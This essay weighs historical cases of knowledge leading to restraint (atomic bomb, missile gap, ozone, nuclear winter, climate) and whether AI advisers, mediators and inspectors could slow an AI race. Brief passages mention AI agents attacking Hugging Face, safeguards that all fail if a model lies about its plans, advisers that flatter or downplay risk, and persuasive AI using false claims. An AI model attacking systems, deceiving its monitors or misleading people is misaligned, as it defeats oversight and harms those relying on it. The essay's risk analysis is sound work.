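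In November 1944, Alsos, an Allied mission that searched for German nuclear research, captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. The capture came eight months before the first American atomic test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

The work went on, and only one scientist is known to have left because of the news. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he recalled that his superior, James Chadwick, told him in October that the Germans were not working on one. Groves had already shocked him by saying at dinner that the bomb's real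 purpose was to subdue the Soviets. But according to The New York Review of Books, Rotblat later said he left because of the news about Germany.

New knowledge changed Rotblat's behavior, because he stopped working on the atomic bomb when he learned that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, he explained why others who had feared a German bomb stayed. Most often they told him that they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

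Only the worry about careers is an incentive in the narrow sense. The hope of ending the war with Japan was a separate reason to build the bomb, and the truth about Germany did not affect it. Secrecy also makes the case a poor test of how scientists would have responded to the facts. Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and Martin Sherwin, the historian who interviewed him, believed that Los Alamos did not hear about the Alsos findings until much later. Scientists who shared Rotblat's view were unlikely to discover that others did too.

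Historians disagree about when Germany stopped being a reason for the United States to build the atomic bomb. Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, argues that the United States had dropped Germany as a target in May 1943, and that by speeding up the work in December 1944 it gave up the chance of a future without nuclear weapons. However, officials discussed targets only briefly in May 1943, at the end of a long meeting about other things. Groves also recalled that Roosevelt asked him in late December 1944 whether he could bomb Germany as well as Japan. This suggests that the aim shifted gradually from deterring Germany to defeating Japan, and that officials had other reasons to continue the project by the time the original one had gone.

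### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this episode to show how an unproven boast can speed up a race. It also shows what happened after the Americans learned that the Soviet Union was not far ahead.

In 1960, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 150 ICBMs ready to launch by mid-1961. The Air Force expected 200, and the Army and Navy 50, according to the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Each service's forecast matched its interests, since the Air Force operated the American ICBMs and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The disagreement could last because of what the CIA (1975) later called "an information gap of major proportions".

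Photographs from Corona satellites, which first came back in August 1960, helped to close that gap, as did documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West. The history site Weapons and Warfare reports that this evidence did not change the official estimates at once, because it contradicted much of what analysts expected and they were not yet sure of Penkovsky. In September 1961, the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), but the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and kept to about 50.

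That same month, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed a large increase in the number of US missiles, though a much smaller one than the armed services wanted. The table compares McNamara's plan with US intelligence estimates of Soviet strength. The later estimates come from documents published by the State Department and The Black Vault, an online archive. The American totals include submarine-launched Polaris missiles.

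| Force | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| American ICBMs and Polaris missiles | 1961 | 122 |
| The same, in McNamara's plan | 1967 | 1,887 |
| The same, in the armed services' proposals | 1967 | 3,569 |
| Soviet ICBM launchers, as estimated at the time | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| The same | October 1963 | 105–120 |
| The same | October 1972 | 1,527 |

The new evidence may have helped McNamara to resist the services. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that McNamara wanted to order 100 more Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBM, while the Air Force wanted 600, and that his plans meant a "slackening" of future production rates. But McNamara's main argument against the larger force was that it would cost $10 billion more and destroy few additional targets. He had heard something similar in January 1961, months before the estimate fell. The State Department's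 *Editorial Note* describes a Pentagon study which found that the United States could keep a strong retaliatory force even against threats far larger than those reported by its intelligence agencies.

The build-up went ahead on the scale he had planned. By 1963, the number of warheads on alert had doubled in two years, according to Time's *Defense*. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris launchers, the totals his memorandum had projected for that year.

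There are two competing explanations for the size of the US missile force. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the strategic scholar Desmond Ball argued that it depended more on domestic politics and bargaining with the Air Force and Congress than on the Soviet threat. Kennedy had campaigned on a promise to close the missile gap, so he could not easily announce that it had never existed and cancel the missiles. McNamara attributed the size of the force to uncertainty about future Soviet forces. In 1961, he wrote that the number of Soviet missiles in the mid-1960s depended on decisions that Soviet leaders might not yet have made. In 1967, he said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had accurate information about the forces the Soviets were planning.

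Better information about Soviet plans, which satellites cannot photograph, would have slowed the race if McNamara was right, but would have made less difference if Ball was. McNamara understood how each side's defences alarmed the other. According to the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* (1967), he warned that a heavy American missile defence would lead the Soviets to build more missiles to overcome it, and in the same speech announced a lighter defence aimed at China. His understanding of the security dilemma seems to have led him to limit the defence he built, but not to give it up.

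Learning the truth about the gap also affected the Soviet Union, which was behind. In October 1961, the American government announced its superiority, and some historians think this exposure helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. The Soviet Union then spent a decade catching up.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, threatened the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and break apart, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone.

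Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but American consumers began to avoid aerosols, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Other propellants were cheap and easy to find. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change, and regulation stalled. The science also seemed to become less alarming as panels of the US National Academy of Sciences lowered their estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

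In May 1985, three researchers at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which no model had predicted. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's role in the talks. The political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), arguing that the hole made people more willing to act on the gloomier interpretations of uncertain science.

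The agreement became a test case in a debate about why states cooperate. In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas argued that "epistemic communities" can change what governments want. These are networks of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence about it and what policy should achieve. In the ozone case, the experts included atmospheric scientists and officials in the US Environmental Protection Agency and the United Nations Environment Programme. Haas argued that they shaped the American position and spread their view to other governments. His account helps to explain why the United States pressed for deep cuts despite its large CFC industry, while several European governments, which relied more on their industries for advice, resisted.

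The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on interests and on the design of the treaty. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country acted, the same cuts would have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits. The United States was therefore in the game called Harmony, where restraint is the best choice whatever the others do.

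Other countries had less to gain, and any of them could have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and taken over the trade in CFCs. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that the Protocol removed this temptation by restricting trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries that did not join. Once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too. In 1990, members also set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

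These accounts overlap more than the debate suggests. Experts found that the benefits were worth trillions of dollars, and without the chemists the American government would not have known that it had an interest in acting. But the experts' task was easier because their advice cost so little to follow. A problem on which experts agreed but restraint was expensive would be a harder test of Haas's theory.

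DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by damaging the ozone layer. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and announced its support for international limits in 1986. In early March 1988, its chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

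DuPont therefore kept its promise when the evidence became strong enough, much as the ignorance diagnosis would predict. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The business scholars James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that regulation suited DuPont's commercial strategy. DuPont also decided for itself what counted as reputable evidence, and it took 13 years to accept that such evidence existed. Amodei's promise to stop if nobody could build AI safely also leaves Anthropic to judge the evidence for itself, and stopping would mean giving up its main business.

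### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study of what smoke from burning cities would do to the climate. They calculated that a large nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. A much smaller attack might do nearly as much damage if it hit enough cities.

If they were right, a country that destroyed its enemy would ruin its own harvests even if it suffered no explosions in return. A successful first strike would be suicide, as in the game Grace calls a suicide race. Sagan argued that both sides should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger such a winter, which he estimated very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

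Other scientists soon disputed the size of the effect. The original model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without oceans, winds or seasons. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder and shorter cooling, which they compared to autumn rather than winter. They also rejected the idea of a sharp threshold, though they thought failed harvests could still kill huge numbers of people. Since 2007, studies using modern climate models have again predicted more severe cooling, but researchers still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

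Leaders on both sides knew about nuclear winter. Ronald Reagan mentioned it in an interview in February 1985, recalling a volcanic eruption that had once left distant countries without a summer. A month later, the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was another reason for its existing policies of deterring war with nuclear weapons and developing a missile defence. Soviet scientists ran their own model and also found severe cooling, so Moscow did not have to rely on American warnings. In 2000, Mikhail Gorbachev said that the knowledge had been "a great stimulus" to act.

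Gorbachev's statement is the strongest evidence that nuclear winter influenced policy, but he made it long after the event and it reflected well on him. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. When he and Reagan agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, Gorbachev was also trying to rescue a struggling economy and had the Chernobyl disaster fresh in his mind, while Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the historian Lawrence Badash found little direct effect on American policy. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives scientists more credit for influencing Soviet policy, since their contacts with Western colleagues helped bring ideas about arms control to the leadership. That influence covered many subjects, including nuclear testing and missile defence, and nobody can say how much of it came from fear of nuclear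 winter.

### Climate change

Knowledge about climate change has grown much faster than efforts to limit it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, probably the most elaborate system governments have ever set up for producing shared expert knowledge, published its first report in 1990. Since then, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent.

Barrett's account explains this better than Haas's. Fossil fuels powered almost the whole economy, and a country that cut its emissions paid the full cost while sharing the benefit with everyone. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would leave the United States about $300 billion worse off. Kyoto also had no effective penalty for staying out, and the United States never ratified it. A defender of Haas could reply that experts persuaded governments to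 set targets and to subsidise solar and wind power when these were still expensive. Emissions have since fallen in many rich countries, partly because clean power became cheap enough to compete.

### What the cases suggest about AI

Knowledge led to restraint most clearly in the case of CFCs. The leading country stood to gain from restricting them even if it acted alone, producers could sell something else, and the treaty penalised countries that stayed out. Climate change shows that good evidence is not enough by itself. Governments also did not need complete evidence to act on CFCs, since they signed the Montreal Protocol before they knew what had caused the ozone hole.

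The type of knowledge mattered too. The Strasbourg documents and the satellite photographs showed that a rival was weaker than people had feared. This removed one reason to hurry, but by then the bomb and the missile programme had other supporters and purposes. An American government that learned China was not racing to superintelligence might likewise keep pursuing it for economic growth or military power. News that an activity harms whoever carries it out is more useful, because it counts against every reason for continuing.

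Five famous cases cannot show how often any of this happens, and each differs from AI in ways that affect the lesson.

| Case | Speed | Who could stop | How people knew the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About a year from the British conclusion to the Strasbourg documents | The US government, which controlled the project | They inferred a German bomb from what their own scientists knew |
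| Missile gap | About 26 months to deliver a new Minuteman | Two governments | They could count launchers, but not future ones |
| Ozone layer | 13 years from the hypothesis to the Protocol | Governments and a few chemical companies with other products | They measured the loss before agreeing to large cuts |
| Nuclear winter | Four years from the study to the missile treaty | Two governments | They relied on models that nobody could safely test |
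| Climate change | More than 35 years since the panel's first report | All the large emitters together | They measured the warming as it happened |

AI leaves less time to learn than missiles or CFCs did. McNamara could plan for fewer missiles partly because he expected to notice a larger Soviet build-up early enough to respond. The leading American AI companies are only months apart, and in September 2026 Amodei thought that AI agents could cause a disaster within a year. If evidence about AI took as long to persuade people as the evidence about CFCs did, it would persuade them many model generations too late.

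Private companies also make many of the main decisions about AI. Kennedy could have ordered fewer missiles without shareholders' approval, and DuPont could stop making CFCs and remain a large chemical company. A frontier developer that stopped building frontier models would lose most of its business, unless it belonged to a larger company such as Google. But a government can regulate a company more easily than it can restrain a rival state.

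The danger from AI is most like nuclear winter, because nobody has seen it at full scale or wants to test it. But researchers can observe parts of it, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the evidence can improve without a catastrophe. That evidence may still be harder to act on than the evidence about ozone, because customers and governments want the same capabilities that make AI dangerous. CFC makers could sell a different gas that kept food just as cold, but AI developers do not yet have a system that is known to be safe and matches their most capable models.

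## What could advice and analysis from AI systems change?

The evidence about CFCs took 13 years to persuade DuPont, and AI developers may not have that long. AI systems might help people understand the danger faster and agree on what to do about it. The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) for building such tools early instead of waiting for the market to supply them. The tools it lists include forecasting systems, fact-checkers, automated negotiators and treaty inspectors.

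AI systems could address several causes of racing by correcting a racer's estimate of the danger or the prize, giving rivals an assessment they both accept, or helping them reach an agreement that each can check. Researchers have measured how well AI systems forecast, persuade and mediate, but they have not measured whether this affects the race.

### Better estimates of the danger

A better estimate would help a company such as Aldgate, the invented developer that races because it underestimates the risk. An AI system might supply one without any new experiments. Suppose a company relies on three safeguards, each of which misses a dangerous plan 20 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same plan less than 1 per cent of the time. An AI system that read the whole safety case might find that all three depend on the model describing its plans honestly. A single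 lie could defeat them all, so the combined failure rate might be as high as 20 per cent. The company's leaders would still have to accept the correction and delay the model.

The best evidence that AI systems can estimate probabilities well comes from forecasting. A typical AI forecaster is a language model with extra software that guides it through a long research process. When Scott Alexander tried one for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. It gave a 7 per cent chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. A competing system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent.

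On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The tournament had hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on the institute's own test. Earlier in the year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected that this would happen in November.

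The claim of parity has critics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute compares new AI systems with an old human score, adjusted by a statistical extrapolation. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at the questions that came with a prediction-market price. After correcting for the large number of entrants, he found that none had reliably beaten the price it was given, and neither had the superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still well ahead of the bots in the second quarter of 2025. Even if AI systems have not quite reached parity, they have improved very quickly.

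Most of these questions have answers within months, but nobody can score an estimate of extinction risk by 2100 in time to use the result. Skill on short-term questions may not help settle long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, although the specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI had been about eight times the superforecasters'.

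AI forecasters may also be weakest at predicting AI progress, the subject that matters most here. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15 per cent chance that a bot would win the cup, and one did in September. Some experts think these misses are a single error, because all AI capabilities tend to rise together, and expect the forecasters to do better in future. If the bias is real, an adviser that shares it would tell a company that the dangerous stage is further away than it is.

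Even a perfect estimate would do little to change the behavior of racers who already understand the danger, such as Boreal, the invented company whose incentives keep it from slowing down alone. But people who agree that AI is dangerous can still be wrong about narrower questions. For example, a convincing analysis of why Anthropic's safeguards would fail would bear directly on Amodei's promise to stop if nobody could build AI safely. Better estimates could also persuade legislators, who can change the incentives of every company at once.

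A more optimistic argument is that doubt about the danger will fade as AI systems reason better. People can argue over the same evidence for decades because human reasoning hardly improves, but each generation of AI systems reasons better than the last. If the danger is real, later systems should be able to establish it more easily, and they will also be doing much of the research and giving much of the advice.

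Developers select AI systems for being useful in research, so a system trained to speed up its maker's work may be biased towards believing that current safety methods are good enough. It might also reason, like its makers, that if it refused to help build its successor, a rival company's AI would go ahead anyway.

### An assessment that both rivals accept

A shared assessment addresses mistrust between rivals. A warning from one company can look like a trick to slow the others down, but a warning from a system they all trust might not. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that AI advisers could prevent a runaway race if people turn to them, if the advisers use reliable methods for finding the truth, and if those methods are similar enough for people to trust one another's advisers.

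Two companies could agree on the question, the evidence and the AI system before either knew the answer. A neutral evaluator could then run the system on both companies' test results and present the system's estimate to them in the same room, which would make the estimate common knowledge.

Goldhaber imagines something similar on a much larger scale. Members of the public would realise that everyone else's AI adviser was reaching the same conclusion about superintelligence, and their agreement would become strong enough to halt the race. Governments would know that their rivals were getting the same strategic advice. He insists that nobody should design the advisers to recommend a halt, because people would then have no reason to trust the advice.

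He also lists reasons for doubt. Advisers might flatter their users, and every developer will claim that its own system is truthful. The companies that build advisers have a strong incentive to make them play down catastrophic risks. Trustworthy advisers may also take longer to build than merely clever ones.

Experiments on persuasion give some evidence about whether people would accept an AI system's assessment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, compares AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how many more points they moved towards the persuader's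 position, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people who had chatted about something neutral.

| Persuader | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

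The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to a charity.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote and how quickly. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

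AI systems' persuasiveness could therefore help either a sound or an unsound assessment win acceptance. A government that knows this has good reason to keep a rival's system away from its leaders. A single conversation also may not change policy for long. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, they found that the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A leader who consults an AI adviser every day might stay persuaded for longer, but the experiments did not test this.

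The companies in the race build most of the systems that could serve as advisers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls a persuasive system can decide which positions it argues for. An AI company could build an adviser that seems balanced on other subjects but favors the company's interests on one that might cost it money.

Advice from a biased system can still be useful evidence if people know the direction of the bias. Suppose that B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. It consults a system from a company that profits from reassurance, and expects the system to warn of the danger in 60 per cent of cases where it is real and 5 per cent where it is not. A warning should raise B's estimate to 75 per cent, while reassurance should lower it only to about 10 per cent. If a second system with the same bias independently gave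 the same warning, the estimate should rise to 97 per cent. But systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so the second warning would usually add less.

None of this helps leaders who cannot tell good advice from bad.

### When one rival changes its estimate

Suppose A and B are both building and both put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for a catastrophe), they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI analysis then convinces A that the risk is 20 per cent.

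If the analysis doesn't persuade B, A keeps building too, as in the earlier case of racers who disagree about the risk, but it sees a treaty differently. When A put the risk at 5 per cent, it would have gained 0.5 by secretly building after B had stopped. At 20 per cent, it would lose 1 by doing so, so inspectors would need to watch only B. A also expects to lose four times as much from the race as before, so it should be willing to offer B more in return for stopping, though showing B the analysis may be a better use of its resources.

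Now suppose the analysis privately persuades both sides. Each believes that the other still puts the risk at 5 per cent and is certain to build, so both carry on. Both would now hold back if they were at least 44 per cent sure that the other would too, but an observer would see no change and might conclude that better understanding makes no difference.

A side that suspects the other has changed its mind may still build. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the analysis has persuaded B, and a 50 per cent chance that B, if persuaded, would be confident enough in A to hold back. A then puts the chance of B holding back at only 30 per cent, so it builds.

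If it is common knowledge that both sides have changed their estimates of the risks, neither has to assume that the other will build. They still face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to hold back only if the other does too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* says of this situation, "The hard part is verification and assurance."

| Who accepts the estimate of 20 per cent | What A does | Outcome |
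|---|---|---|
| Only A | Builds, because B will | A race, though A would keep to a treaty without inspections |
| Both, but neither knows about the other | Builds, because it thinks B will | A race that either would leave if the other did |
| Both, and this is common knowledge | Holds back if at least 44 per cent sure that B will | Joint restraint or a race, depending on assurance |

A smaller change, to 8 per cent, would have left both sides in a prisoner's dilemma. The result could also be undone if the persuasion wore off. If A's estimate faded as much as attitudes did in the AI persuasion experiments, it would fall from 20 to about 7 per cent within a year, and A would again want to cheat. This is only an illustration, since beliefs about catastrophe may last longer than opinions about UK policy.

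The analysis could also be wrong. If the real risk were still 5 per cent and both sides stopped because of a false alarm, each would get 0 instead of an expected −0.45 from racing. They would be better off because this model treats the winner's gain as the loser's loss. If AI brought large benefits to both, such as new medicines, a false alarm would make them lose those benefits. False reassurance is more dangerous. If the risk were 20 per cent and an adviser convinced both that it was 5 per cent, they would miss a possible agreement and enter a race worth −1.8 to each.

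### Finding, drafting and checking agreements

Help with agreements is the most promising kind for Boreal, because it addresses the collective-action problem without requiring anyone to change their mind about the danger. Rivals may fail to agree because they never find terms that suit both. For example, suppose one company would lose 8 units by pausing training and 2 by delaying its releases, while the other would lose 2 by pausing and 8 by delaying. If each company does half of both, each loses 5. If the first delays its releases and the second pauses training, each loses only 2. If both deals improve safety equally, and that improvement is worth 4 to each company, only the second deal is acceptable.

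An automated negotiator could search for such trades, even among many parties, and draft the terms. Forethought suggests it could also process each side's private information in complete confidence. A company could tell it which concession would hurt least without telling its rival. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that, before a meeting, talks privately to each side and writes a report for a human mediator.

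Tests of AI mediators have involved much smaller disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people to play an online seller whose customer claims to have received the wrong basketball shirt. The two sides argued about a refund, their hostile reviews of each other and an apology. Each dispute had no mediator, a human mediator or an AI mediator based on GPT-5.

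The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that they also helped people reach better joint deals was only marginally significant. The human mediators were novices recruited online, so the study does not show how AI systems would compare with experienced diplomats. An AI system also played the buyer in every dispute, and the mediators could see both sides' priorities, which rival states would try to hide.

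Separate AI negotiators could create a new kind of mistrust. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's AI models bought and sold personal belongings for employees in its San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the 69 participants got better prices when stronger models represented them, and those with weaker models did not realise that they were losing out. A government that feared having the weaker negotiator might refuse to use one, or might race to build a better one. A single mediator that both sides had tested would avoid this problem.

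Once rivals have agreed, each needs to know that the other is complying. Forethought suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Such an inspector might read a data centre's records and report only whether anyone had started a forbidden training run. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B has stopped. If the inspector would catch 80 per cent of secret runs and never raise a false alarm, a clean report should raise A's confidence to 83 per cent, just above the 81 per cent it needs at a perceived risk of 12 per cent.

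The inspector would fail if B could train a model in a data centre that A did not know about, or tamper with the records or the inspector itself. No inspector or negotiator can help if one side is in Deadlock, because that side doesn't want a joint halt on any terms. Forethought also warns that better tools for coordination could help a small group seize power or let someone extort opponents with credible threats. The tools could also commit humanity to an arrangement before people are wise enough to choose well.

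### Forecasts of what winning would bring

Some developers and states may race because they overestimate the benefits of winning. An AI forecaster could help officials by breaking "winning" into specific questions. If the United States reached superintelligence six months before China, how likely would China be to catch up, steal the system or attack first? Would American democracy survive? An official who had expected a permanent and harmless victory might then value a lead less and have less reason to risk a catastrophe for it.

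These are conditional forecasts, meaning estimates of what will happen if something else does, and AI systems have not yet proved good at making them. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted in 2026 thought the systems were still worse than the best human forecasters.

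An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead, because it may not distinguish cause from correlation. Suppose a forecaster finds that American democracy would probably be weaker in worlds where the United States wins. Winning might have caused the damage, or the United States might have won because its government had already overridden the usual checks to go faster. To separate these explanations, an AI system could compare many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast one by one. The institute is testing how well AI systems make such causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

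Nobody can replay an AI race in this way, and no country has won one before. Evidence about long-range forecasts is also scarce. Alexander knows of only one study of forecasts over 25 years, and it tested people, not AI systems. An AI system's answer about the balance of power in 2050 would therefore deserve much less trust than its answer about the next election.

More accurate forecasts might also make winning look better. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argued that the winner could use the resources of a large part of the universe for its own values, which might make the prize as large as the loss from a catastrophe. If its rival had stopped, a racer who accepted this should build at any risk of catastrophe below 50 per cent, instead of only below 10 per cent. The same reader thought that most of a loser's values would probably survive if the winner shared many of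 them. That would make losing less frightening, so a racer would need less assurance before holding back.

Even good forecasts may not change decisions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that working out how to use accurate forecasts may be harder than producing them. A forecast that winning the race would harm the public would not stop a chief executive who expected to benefit personally.

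### Would the advice arrive in time?

AI systems that could improve how governments and companies make decisions may appear only shortly before systems that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose AI advice became good enough in January 2027, and governments took 18 months to trust it and agree on limits. The advice would help only if the most dangerous systems came after mid-2028. One version of this objection puts the minimum gap needed at about three years, because large institutions rarely change faster than that, even with help. A single developer that ignored the advice could also build a dangerous system a few months after everyone else had stopped.

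Forethought replies that timing is partly a matter of choice. People can collect training data for a useful tool, design tests for it, give it more computing power, or persuade institutions to prepare for it. This might bring some tools forward by only a few weeks or months, but when AI is advancing quickly, that could be enough for a safeguard to arrive before the danger it addresses. Building a useful tool also requires less agreement than delaying a dangerous one, because anyone can start alone.

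The most urgent decisions may not require large institutions to change. A handful of people could act on a convincing assessment within weeks, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. A short pause could give governments time to catch up, but it would help less if the next step required a treaty between the United States and China.

Another worry is that the philosophical and strategic competence of frontier AI systems will lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, discusses whether this lag is inevitable. A developer can check automatically whether a program runs, but has no similar test for advice about how much risk of extinction is worth accepting. Automating research is also more profitable than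 automating philosophy. A system with this imbalance could help a company build its next model but be of little help in deciding whether to build it.

Dai wants to pause AI development as soon as possible and use some of the time to improve AI systems' philosophical competence. This plan requires restraint before AI systems can give the wise advice that others hope will lead to restraint. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It argues that philosophy could advance quickly because it needs no physical experiments, and that AI systems can probably imitate whatever allows people to make progress in it. Very capable systems might also find ways to train philosophically competent successors, but they may arrive too late to influence the decision to build them.

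The abilities that make an AI system a good adviser also make it worth racing for. A developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months by using AI to bet on a prediction market. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasting tools, and that another forecasting company, Mantic, has worked for the British government. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told the newspaper that he was a little scared because "maybe Russia or China has better systems". A government that feared its rivals had better systems would have another reason to race.

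The AI progress that produces better advice could also raise the stakes enough to cancel the benefit of that advice. In the worked example, both sides could hold back at a risk of 20 per cent if each was at least 44 per cent sure that the other would too. If the same progress doubled both the value of winning and the harm from losing, each would need to be at least 89 per cent sure. If the analysis had raised their estimates of the risk only to 15 per cent, they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma, because the risk needed to escape it would have risen from 10 to 18 per cent.

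Better advice does not always require more powerful models. Alexander reports that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasters, which start-ups build by adding software and data to existing models. The start-ups can also test changes to a system's instructions by giving it only the information available before a past event and checking whether its forecast improves. They could keep doing this even if frontier developers stopped training more capable models.
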